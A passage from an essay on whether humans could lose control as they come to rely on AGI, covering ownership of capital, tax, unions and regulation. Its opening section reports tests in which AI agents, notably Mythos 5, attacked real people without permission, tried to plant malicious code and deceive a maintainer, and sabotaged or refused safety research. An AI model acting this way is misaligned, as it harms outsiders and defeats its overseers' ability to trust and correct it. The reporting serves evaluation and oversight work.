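In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a serious incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Some of the agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 such actions. In the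 worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed and caused no real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. Cyber Daily reports that a setup mistake had also left the tasks without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme approaches. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. AISI said it had not been clear before that models needed this instruction if they had alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend.

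AISI later replayed the situation to find out why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it whether going ahead would be harmful, it often said yes, but it went ahead anyway. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. These replays all started from one point in the original run, so 83 per cent is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

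Mythos 5 was trying to finish the job it had been given, and it disregarded limits that a human contractor would have taken for granted, so it would be misleading to call this a rebellion. The incident supports the survey's worry about unstated values, and the comparison with incomplete contracts, much more than the idea of a machine with plans of its own. It is little evidence of whether a model would resist replacement. But the gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is reason to doubt that we could find out whether an AGI is trustworthy by asking it.

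Claude models also gained access to real computer systems in other tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These models had more of an excuse. Anthropic says the testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. A search of Anthropic's records found four incidents of this kind and no others as severe.

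Other tests were more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed case, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. Refusing is also disobedience, but a user notices it at once and can try another model. In later tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview carried on with sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share the problem.

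The large differences between models give Hanson's argument some support, since buyers who could see them could choose the better-behaved model. But these differences are hard to see. AISI considers it much harder to establish whether a model will misbehave given the opportunity than to measure what it can do. Its tests also cover only a limited number of situations, while an AGI would by definition have to work in domains that were new to it.

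### Turning against people, or obeying too few of them

The reliance argument has two versions, and only one of them requires AGIs to stop obeying.

In the *disobedience version*, AGIs turn against their users after people have come to rely on them. Sotala and Yampolskiy's clause suggests this version. Besides the four steps, it needs AGIs that don't do what their users want. This fault must stay hidden or uncorrected until replacing the AGIs has become too difficult. It must also affect a large share of AGIs at about the same time, because otherwise people could switch to those that still obeyed. For the result to be a catastrophe, the AGIs must also care too little about human survival to avoid doing enormous harm.

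Better knowledge of how AGIs work could refute this version. If developers could examine a system and establish that it would accept correction even in situations it had never encountered, people would have little reason to fear that its behaviour would change later. A long record of good conduct would not be enough. This version would also fail if AGIs were cheap to replace, even if they were rather unreliable, because people could get rid of any that disobeyed.

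In the *obedience version*, every AGI does what somebody wants, but people as a whole still lose influence. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that automation could transfer more and more wealth and power to the owners of AGIs, and that AGIs could help someone plan a military operation or a political takeover. A government whose police, tax office and army consisted of obedient AGIs would need very little cooperation from its citizens. Owners might also lose control. If each company's AGI served it faithfully and competition kept every company from slowing down, the result could be one that no owner would have chosen, as in Critch's story of the production web.

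In this version of the argument, the AGIs can work as intended. It requires that people's work become unnecessary, so that they lose the leverage their work gives them. It also requires that those who command the AGIs be unwilling to look after everyone else, or unable to because of competition, and that everyone else have no other way to make them. Step 4 would then mean that most people have no authority to replace an AGI, even if replacing one were cheap. Their loss of influence wouldn't count as a catastrophe by the survey's definition unless it also led to deaths on a vast scale, through violence or neglect.

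Evidence about institutions could refute the version of the argument in which AGIs stay obedient, but discoveries about AGIs' motives could not. That version would be much less convincing if governments still answered to voters in countries where machines did most of the work, or if competing companies agreed on limits and kept to them.

The versions can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a hospital's AGI secretly followed its developer's orders, the hospital would call it disobedient, but the developer wouldn't. A remedy for one version can make the other worse. Rulers have sometimes fallen because their soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, and an AGI that accepted every order would not refuse. An AGI that rejected wicked orders would protect better against tyranny, but people would then depend on its judgement about which orders were wicked. Developers already train models to refuse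 some requests, so they aren't aiming for complete subservience.

If AGIs obeyed, the most important question would be whom they obeyed. People who did no useful work could still have a say if they owned the AGIs.

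## Would owning the machines keep people in charge?

Economists' main reply to the reliance argument is that people would stay in charge because they would own the machines. A retired couple with shares in a power company can vote on who runs it without ever having worked in a power station. If AGIs did nearly all the work, most people might be in that position. They would live on the income from capital, meaning assets such as machines, buildings, patents and company shares, and the machines would take orders from them as owners. This is a good reason to expect that people could be comfortable, but a much weaker reason to expect that they would stay in control.

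### What owners could expect

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected the owners of land and machine-related businesses to grow rich enough for humans to live comfortably, "even if not as all-powerful gods". In the growth model where wages halve every two years, Hanson found that income per person could still rise rapidly if people kept a constant fraction of all capital. Economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2011), summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". People would keep getting richer, as economist Julian Simon had predicted, while machines multiplied until each earned only enough to keep itself running.

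People could live comfortably on a very small share of a large enough fortune. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the example of American billionaires donating 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad, and estimates that their wealth would have to double 16 times before this share came to the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth. That would take about 375 years at 3 per cent growth, but only 24 years if wealth doubled every 18 months, as output does in Hanson's model.

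In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) describes a world in which robots do most of the work and make most of the concrete decisions, while humans "might perhaps" go on choosing high-level policies. He says robots dominate such a world, and he doesn't promise that their owners would rule it. Econlib reports that in a later debate with Caplan, Hanson accepted that tractors already dominate farming in this sense. But a farmer decides where the tractor goes, and a farm's owner would have much less to decide if robots made most of the concrete decisions.

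Bostrom likewise expects capital, including AI, to earn all the income. As *Superintelligence 17* summarizes his view, people who own capital become very wealthy, and those who don't may receive a small fraction of other people's wealth through charity or redistribution. He also warns that if every new mind, human or digital, received resources from a common pool, the population would probably grow until resources ran short, and programs can multiply much faster than people. Requiring whoever creates a mind to provide for it would prevent this.

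Most people can live comfortably on capital only if they own some of it or depend on those who do, and only if that property is safe. To stay in charge, they must also control what they own and save enough for their wealth to grow as fast as the economy.

### Who would the owners be?

Ownership is far from universal now. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The poorer half of Americans have about half of their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses don't help build or run robots. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so small investors can't easily buy shares in them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

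Trammell argues that after full automation, without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who started out richest, saved the most and invested for the long run. Someone who wastes an inheritance today can still get a job, but a family that spent its capital in a fully automated economy could probably never recover. The forecast is less certain if the rich stop earning higher returns than everyone else, and Trammell grants that AI might make it easier to pool small savings. But if the forecast is right, owning the machines would keep only a few people in charge.

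Martin Ford, a writer on automation, doubts that even the owners would do well. In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, he objects that shares are valuable only if companies can expect customers. If wages collapse, companies lose most of their customers, and share prices would then depend on spending by Hanson's owners, whose income depends on share prices. Ford is right that companies need customers, but those customers don't have to be ordinary workers. Rich owners, governments and other machine-run companies could buy the output instead, which would keep share prices up but give companies less reason to make what most people need.

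### Law instead of shared values

In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that good law matters more than giving machines good values, the goal of many people who worry about AGI. He compared living among very capable robots to retiring abroad. A pensioner needs her new neighbours to obey the laws against theft and murder, but not to share her opinions. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans, people's "retirement income" should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world.

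If robots relied on the same law as people to protect their property from one another, a ruling that anyone could take a human's savings might make the robots' own savings less safe. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post by Hanson, therefore recommends that people and robots live intermingled, settle disputes through the same institutions, and have as few formal legal differences as possible. Hanson adds that if the robots were brain emulations, people would also have allies among them, because retired emulations would have just as much to fear from wars and revolutions.

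But a society can protect property among its own members while taking it from others. In the nineteenth century, American settlers bought, sold and inherited land under their own laws while their government drove Native Americans off much of it. AGIs could similarly respect one another's property while taking people's. Hanson's recommendations are meant to prevent this, but they work only as long as somebody upholds the shared law. He notes that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn that law. And if AGIs did most of the work of courts and police forces, people's property would depend on those AGIs' obedience or good values, which Hanson hoped to make less important.

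### How a rich owner's share can shrink

Suppose that all capital earns 30 per cent a year after running costs, in an economy that grows much faster than today's. People start with 99 per cent of the capital. They spend half of what it earns and reinvest the rest, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year. Machine-run firms with no human owners hold the other 1 per cent and reinvest everything they earn, so their wealth grows by 30 per cent a year. The table shows the wealth of someone who starts with $200,000 of capital. The numbers are invented, and the dollars are adjusted for inflation.

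| Year | What the person spends in a year | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | 99% |
| 10 | $121,000 | 97% |
| 20 | $491,000 | 90% |
| 30 | $2.0 million | 71% |
| 40 | $8.0 million | 42% |
| 50 | $32.5 million | 18% |

The person gets richer every year and may see nothing wrong, but after about 38 years the firms own more than half of everything.

To keep their share, people must reinvest enough for their wealth to grow as fast as the economy. This used to be easier because, as Hanson notes, investment returns have exceeded economic growth through most of history. An owner who earned 5 per cent in an economy growing by 3 per cent could spend two-fifths of the returns and keep the same share. In the example of the firms, growth approaches the rate of return as the firms' share rises, until owners can't spend any of their returns without their share shrinking.

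The result depends heavily on how much people spend. If they spent only 1 per cent of their returns, the firms would take nearly 2,000 years to own half of all wealth. But at the start, only the rich could live on so little of their returns. In the first year, someone with $20 million would have $60,000 to spend, while someone with $200,000 would have $600.

The firms' lack of human owners matters just as much. When an ordinary company reinvests its profits, its shareholders own the new machines too. If people owned all the machine-run firms, they would still own everything, however fast the firms grew. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano similarly argues that someone with 1 per cent of the world's resources would own about 1 per cent of its machine minds and receive 1 per cent of their earnings. The owner could probably also give new machines the right values, and so keep the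 same share of influence. But Christiano also raises the troubling possibility that much of the influence over the future will pass to machines with alien values. The saving problem arises only if machines acquire wealth of their own.

### What happened to the aristocrats

Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that machines would acquire such wealth even without war or theft. The essay compares people who live off AGIs to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but were minor players at best within 100 to 200 years.

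One reason was that capital changed form. Factories and railways earned much more than farmland, and most of the growth was in new businesses, which outsiders found hard to invest in. Another was that landlords could no longer tell how much rent to charge. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could demand nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus. He didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept what it earned above the rent. Beren expects AI agents to keep some of the value they create for the same reason, and to use it to build up their own capital.

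Even if people lost only 1 per cent of their share to machines in each round of growth, they would have less than half of it left after 69 rounds. Beren thinks that established owners capture less than half of the value in a changing economy. If people lost half of their share in each round, they would have less than 1 per cent of it left after seven rounds.

These arguments give more reason to think that individual owners will lose power than that humanity will. People already own the new kind of capital, including the chips, the data centres and the AI companies. If wealth moves from landlords to investors in AI, people still own it. The aristocrats lost power to industrialists who worked for themselves and could legally keep what they earned. An AI agent can work for itself and keep its earnings only if the law allows it, its owner is careless, or it deceives people. In a discussion of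 *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that if people could make competitive AIs loyal, it would be as if most industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching the aristocrats.

Other readers disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this average counts only the families that survived, and that revolutions, conquests and land reforms ruined many others. One of them cited an estimate of 3 to 4 million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe and doubted that many of their descendants live on rents.

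Both sides can find support in the history of Britain's landed families. The Grosvenor family owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive districts of London, and it is still among the richest families in the country. But landed families as a class lost much of their political control. The House of Lords, which they had long dominated, lost its power to veto most laws in 1911. The Grosvenors kept their property because British governments mostly respected it, unlike those of revolutionary France or Russia, where many nobles lost both their land and their power.

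### Directing what you own

Owners can lose control long before they lose their property. Beren observes that investors can usually do little more than stop the worst abuses, because managers know much more about the company and have a stronger interest in each decision. AI managers would know even more and work faster. Beren therefore thinks people might become unable in practice to regain control while they still owned most of the economy.

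Suppose a woman owns a small part of 5,000 companies through her pension fund. If each company holds ten votes a year and she needs ten minutes to think about each one, voting would take her more than 8,000 hours a year, about four times the hours of a full-time job. An AI adviser could learn her views and vote for her, which would give her more say than most small shareholders have today. But she would have to trust the adviser, which would be as hard for her to check as the companies' AI managers.

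A founder who owns most of a single company can control it much better than small shareholders can, because one person can learn the business and dismiss its managers. This is a problem for the idea that people could stay in charge by owning the machines. If ownership is spread widely, each owner has little influence and little reason to pay attention. Concentrated owners could direct the machines more effectively, but most people wouldn't be among them.

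### When a smaller share starts to hurt

Some people would accept losing control in exchange for great wealth. Whether they could keep that wealth depends on whether this relative disempowerment would become absolute, leaving people struggling to meet basic needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that rapid growth could hide the early stage, even if almost all economic activity eventually served AI operations. AIs might then outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. As the number of human customers shrank, companies might also stop making resource-intensive goods for them and let the supply chains decay. Entertainment could remain very cheap while food and housing became unaffordable.

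The saving example shows how this could happen to someone whose income keeps rising. By year 40 the person spends 268 times as much as at the start, but the world's total wealth is 626 times as large. If the price of land has risen as much as total wealth, each year's spending would buy only 43 per cent as much land as at the start, and by year 50 only 18 per cent. A falling share of wealth matters little for goods that machines can make more of, but a great deal for things in fixed supply. People who already owned a home and some farmland would be safe from rising prices as long as they didn't have to sell, but tenants would not be.

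Hanson's main example of this problem in *Seek Peace, Not Values* is rich newcomers outbidding others for houses with sea views. He thinks modest savings and secure property rights would be enough to keep many people's descendants alive. That is reasonable if people need little land and energy to stay alive, and if AGIs don't want most of what there is. In his brain emulation scenario, the emulations crowd into a few cities and could easily buy the rest of the Earth but don't bother. Other kinds of AGI might have more use for it. Trammell estimates that natural resources account for no more than about 5 per cent of world income today. He thinks the share might stay low for a long time, but expects it to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. Hanson himself writes that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

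### Should AIs be able to hold property?

Some legal scholars want to deliberately let AIs own property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law is likely to trap people and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though conflict would do great harm to both. They propose giving AIs the same rights as companies to make contracts, own property and sue. An AGI that could profit from peaceful trade would gain more by cooperating, so rebellion would be worthwhile only if it had a better chance of success.

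*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more limited arrangement called an "A-corp", a company that AIs run but identifiable humans own. It could hold property and be a party to contracts and lawsuits, and a digital certificate would link each of its official actions to its owners. It is meant for cases like the paper's example, in which a user accepts an AI app's offer to speed up their home internet connection. A swarm of agents from several developers does so by using other people's networks without permission, including a defence contractor's. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one was responsible.

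A court could then fine the A-corp, seize its assets or close it down. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would influence the AIs as well as the owners, because the AIs would need the A-corp's money and computing power to achieve their goals. The AIs would therefore have reason to obey the law and keep unreliable agents away from the certificate. The idea has some precedent, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software partly governs.

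A-corps could be dangerous because they would help AIs accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to somebody anyway, perhaps to a few AI companies, and that governments could more easily tax or restrict an A-corp's registered property. They also expect people to keep the vote. Their reply gives good reason to think the wealth would be easier to find, but less reason to think governments would remain willing and able to control it, because rich A-corps could lobby as other rich companies do.

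Human ownership reduces the danger, since an A-corp's reinvested profits would still belong to its owners. But Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all the assets as dividends, leaving the AIs with nothing to lose. They suggest that a sensible owner might pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. If the AIs could save and reinvest that salary, they would be in the same position as the firms that started with 1 per cent. A law could prevent this by letting AIs spend their earnings but not save them, though they would then have less to lose.

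Beren takes the opposite approach and wants to prevent AIs from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* says it would be better for people and AIs to share power peacefully than for humanity to keep its monopoly. Beren thinks such a ban is feasible partly because companies have little commercial reason to build AIs that pursue long-term goals independently. That seems too optimistic, because an AGI that manages a pension fund is worth more if it can stick to a plan for decades without supervision.

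## Would governments and the public step in?

A law that reserves judges' jobs for people, or stops AIs from saving what they earn, works only if a government passes it and keeps enforcing it. The reliance argument assumes nobody will do enough of this to change the outcome. Its four steps include employers, customers and machines but leave out strikes, elections and riots.

### The case that people would resist

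The most detailed criticism of this omission is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences. It examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society collapses. Both accounts rely only on feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička objects that harm also provokes reactions that reduce it. If automation threw many people out of work, for example, they might elect a government that restricted it.

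His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects often didn't last. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and the mills kept their machines. These cases are good evidence that people will fight a technology that threatens their living, but they give little reason to expect those people to win.

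Jedlička gives two better reasons to expect effective resistance to AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. People also act on their beliefs, even false ones. Customers who think a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A forecast about AI could have the opposite effect, because people who expected machines to take control might prevent it. Jedlička calls the point at which reactions to the *expected* arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development the "social singularity".

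He also expects countries to respond differently. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. People might therefore lose influence in one country and keep it in another, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a global and permanent loss.

But he also explains why resistance might fail. As AI spreads, more people will work for AI companies or for businesses that depend on them, and these "AI-loyalists" could spend a great deal of money defending the technology. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. His criticism therefore raises a problem for the reliance argument but doesn't refute it.

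### Could people lose the means to resist?

*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why people might be unable to use the state or public opinion to regain economic influence they had lost to AI, though Jedlička thinks the explanation is too brief. It argues that companies can use their wealth to influence governments and the public. The tobacco industry did this for decades, and AI companies could become far richer than tobacco companies ever were. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they grew.

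Solving one problem can also create another. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people who had lost their jobs could live well. But they would depend on the officials who made the payments, and those officials would no longer need their taxes.

This is a serious reply, but most of it concerns a late stage, when machines already do most of the work and much of the policing. In 2026 employers still need staff and governments still need human police. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would act while they still had the means. They might not if the harm became obvious only after they had lost those means. Jedlička himself mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear after whole economies had come to depend on them.

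### The comparison with oil-rich states

Governments have long needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this need helps explain why states built schools and extended political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments that needed skilled workers educated the people who later made those countries democracies.

AI could change where governments get their money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a fraction of national output:

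*s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is the labour share, and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If *ε* is 0.5, a government can raise at most 40 per cent of output from taxes on work when the labour share is 50 per cent, but only about 5 per cent when the labour share is 5 per cent. In the second case, it would have to get most of its income from another source, probably AI.

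Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such governments can give ordinary citizens less attention, because they don't need the public's taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by AI profits might do the same.

One weakness of the comparison is that Norway, which Irwin and colleagues count as a rentier state, is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It already had free elections and independent courts when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. A country that is democratic when AI profits arrive might also stay democratic, at least if its citizens set the rules for the money early.

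Oil wealth without democracy doesn't always make people poor, either. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly well off but have little say in government, which is close to relative disempowerment. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of countries like Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that taxation matters so much. Many Americans pay no federal income tax and can still vote. He thinks people's influence comes mainly from what they could do if a government went too far, such as rebel or stop working. But being needed isn't enough to give people political power. Foreign workers do most of the work in several Gulf states and have almost no political power, partly because governments can deport them.

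The oil comparison may be too optimistic in two respects. Rulers of oil states still need human soldiers and police, but a government with obedient machines might not. Governments can also tax oil fields because the fields can't be moved, whereas AI companies can move profits to countries with low taxes, as Irwin and colleagues point out, so many governments might lose tax revenue from workers without gaining much from AI.

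### The cost of holding back alone

A government that wanted to limit reliance on AI would have to consider what other countries were doing. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, but one adopts limits that hold its growth to 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 6 per cent. After about 24 years, the second country's economy is twice the size of the first's, and it can probably afford a much stronger army. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence. It therefore treats limits on AI's influence mostly as "stopgaps".

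How far a limit on AI sets a country back depends largely on whether it slows growth or only raises costs. If keeping human judges and doctors cost a country 5 per cent of its output, but it otherwise grew as fast as its rival, it would stay 5 per cent behind. Keeping AI out of research and engineering could cost far more, because it would slow growth and the loss would compound each year.

Mowshowitz thinks that limiting the use of AI will be much harder than limiting its development. Only a few companies can train the strongest models, but millions of firms and individuals want to use them. He doubts that people who can't agree to pause development could agree to limit use. He is right that users far outnumber developers, but an agreement needs to include only those who compete with one another. A hospital in Lyon doesn't compete with one in Texas, so France could require human doctors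 without other countries' agreement. It would find it much harder to require human chip designers or drone pilots, because its chip companies and military compete with foreign ones.

The economist Tyler Cowen is less worried. In a response that Mowshowitz quotes, he observes that an individual has never had much bargaining power against a united society, yet societies seldom unite to exploit individuals. He thinks AIs in China and America are also unlikely to conspire, and expects them to keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replies that people could lose influence without any conspiracy. Each firm could put an AI in charge to keep up with its rivals, and people would have to cooperate on a huge scale to prevent this. Mowshowitz's reply is convincing, because competition between AI-run firms may stop any one of them from becoming too powerful but doesn't give any of them a reason to put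 people back in charge.

Hanson also argued in IEEE Spectrum that if laws banned machine workers without "global and draconian enforcement", the profits from using them would soon create a "sprawling, unruly black market". He thought modest enforcement could maintain only limited restrictions.

How true this is depends on how easily people can hide what they are doing. An accountant could run a downloaded model on an office computer and sign the results, and an inspector would be unlikely to notice. But a bank that let an illegal system approve mortgages would leave thousands of records, and any employee could report it. Rich countries have almost eliminated child labour from their factories even though children are cheap to employ. A general ban on machine workers would probably fail, as Hanson expected, but a rule about who may approve a mortgage or sentence a prisoner would be much easier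 to enforce.

### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They favoured limits in 40 of them, Bonatesta reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. One Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

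The results are some evidence against the view that money already decides such questions. A campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. The figure comes from one side of the dispute, but even a much smaller advantage would normally help. Citizens rather than elected officials started more than half of the measures. Data centers were also an issue in bigger races. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

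The votes are likely to slow AI development only slightly. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many measures apply only to large projects, typically those that need more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Companies can also build elsewhere, and the owners of existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they face less new competition.

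The measures do even less to limit reliance on AI. Residents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and pollution, which would concern them whatever the data centres were used for. A town can ban data centres and still use AI to mark its pupils' homework and sort its planning applications. If enough places restricted building, computing might become so expensive that some employers kept human workers instead of using AI, but 40 local votes are far too few to have that effect.

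### Letters, essays and a six-week delay

Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The letter itself did not slow development or limit reliance on AI, but it complicates Jedlička's picture of two opposing camps, because he would expect people whose salaries depend on the technology to defend AI loyally.

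Two months later, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law. Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

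Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law Amodei proposes, which would cover only the companies with the most advanced models. They would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. After producing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei has not proposed specific levels.

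Amodei wants a law because a company that slows down voluntarily may fall behind if others don't, a problem that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published a statement within hours, proposing flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence could exceed people's. The statement is some evidence that competitors can move towards common rules, though neither company has to follow the other's proposal.

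Anthropic did act alone when it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At the rate METR measured, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks. The delay could have lost Anthropic roughly that much progress at most, and probably less, because it continued smaller-scale research.

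Outsiders can't easily check even this much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so customers had more to rely on than before. Amodei hopes that a leading company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying in the lead also pushes those rivals to build more powerful AI faster.

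The delay slowed development a little, and Amodei's law would slow it more. Neither limits how much of its work a hospital or ministry may hand over to AI. A regulator that blocked the release of a model would prevent reliance on that model, but customers would keep using the models they already had. Safer models might increase reliance, because people hand over more work to systems they trust. Slower development would still help if governments used the extra time to prepare.

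### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would both have to agree to any worldwide slowdown. Amodei welcomed the White House's decision in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't slow AI development or limit how much people rely on AI.

After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in November, China called for AI to remain under human control in its account of the meeting. American officials spoke of an agreement that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included it. Such a rule could be very valuable because it would limit reliance on AI in the military, where competition is fiercest. To have much effect, it would need to define what counts as taking part, because an officer who has five seconds to approve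 each target a machine selects is taking part in the decision but has hardly any influence over it.

### What unions have won

Union contracts come closest to limiting reliance on AI directly. Jedlička cites the Writers Guild of America, whose members went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike bars film and television studios from requiring writers to use AI or treating AI-generated text as a writer's work in order to pay people less. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees, so the contract protects their pay and credit more than their habit of writing unaided.

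Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went further, with a 2018 contract that ruled out fully automated terminals for as long as it lasted. Ports therefore kept people who knew how to move containers, whom they would need if the machines failed. This may have made shipping slower or more expensive for consumers.

Both unions won because their employers couldn't manage without them, so workers can get such terms only before their replacements are ready. A contract also expires, and the next one may be weaker. These agreements support both Jedlička's claim that people resist and the claim in *Gradual Disempowerment* that resistance gets harder as machines improve.

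### Would a tax on AI help?

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and produce. An AI company would add a percentage to each customer's bill and pass it on to the government of the country where the customer lived, wherever the computers were. Countries with no AI companies of their own would therefore benefit too.

The companies that rent out computing power would check the token counts. If they couldn't do this reliably from outside the model, the government could charge a standard rate for each type of model or, as a last resort, demand access to the model. Irwin and colleagues admit that researchers haven't worked out how to do the first two methods. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a downloaded model on its own machines. Small countries might face retaliation, as when the United States threatened tariffs against countries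 that taxed digital services, so Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together.

This tax is a promising way to raise money, but it would do very little to limit reliance on AI, because it would apply only to final customers. A furniture maker that used AI to choose suppliers would pay nothing. Even without that exemption, the tax would have to be enormous to change employers' choices. In the invented example of a firm comparing a worker who costs $60,000 a year with a general AI system that costs $37,000, only $10,000 of the system's cost was for running it. A 10 per cent tax on that amount would add $1,000. The tax would have to be 230 per cent to make the system as expensive as the worker.

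A token tax could also make a government independent of its citizens, a danger that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Taxing what people buy is safer in this respect than taxing companies' profits, because the government would still need customers with money to spend. But that advantage would disappear if machines became the main customers.

### Reserving decisions for people

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests laws that require human oversight of critical decisions. Mowshowitz doubts they would work. An AI could pay somebody to sign whatever it decided, and honest reviewers might defer to the AI. Reviewers who disagreed would slow decisions down and might lose their jobs.

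These are good objections to a law that requires only a signature. A stronger law would require people to make some decisions without AI help. A court could choose one case in 20 at random and have the judge decide it before seeing the AI's advice. If such a case took four times as long as an assisted one, the court's total work would rise by 15 per cent. The court would learn how often its judges and its AI disagreed, and the judges would stay in practice. The rule would be easiest to keep in courts and public offices because they have no competitors to undercut them.

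### Paying people to stay in practice

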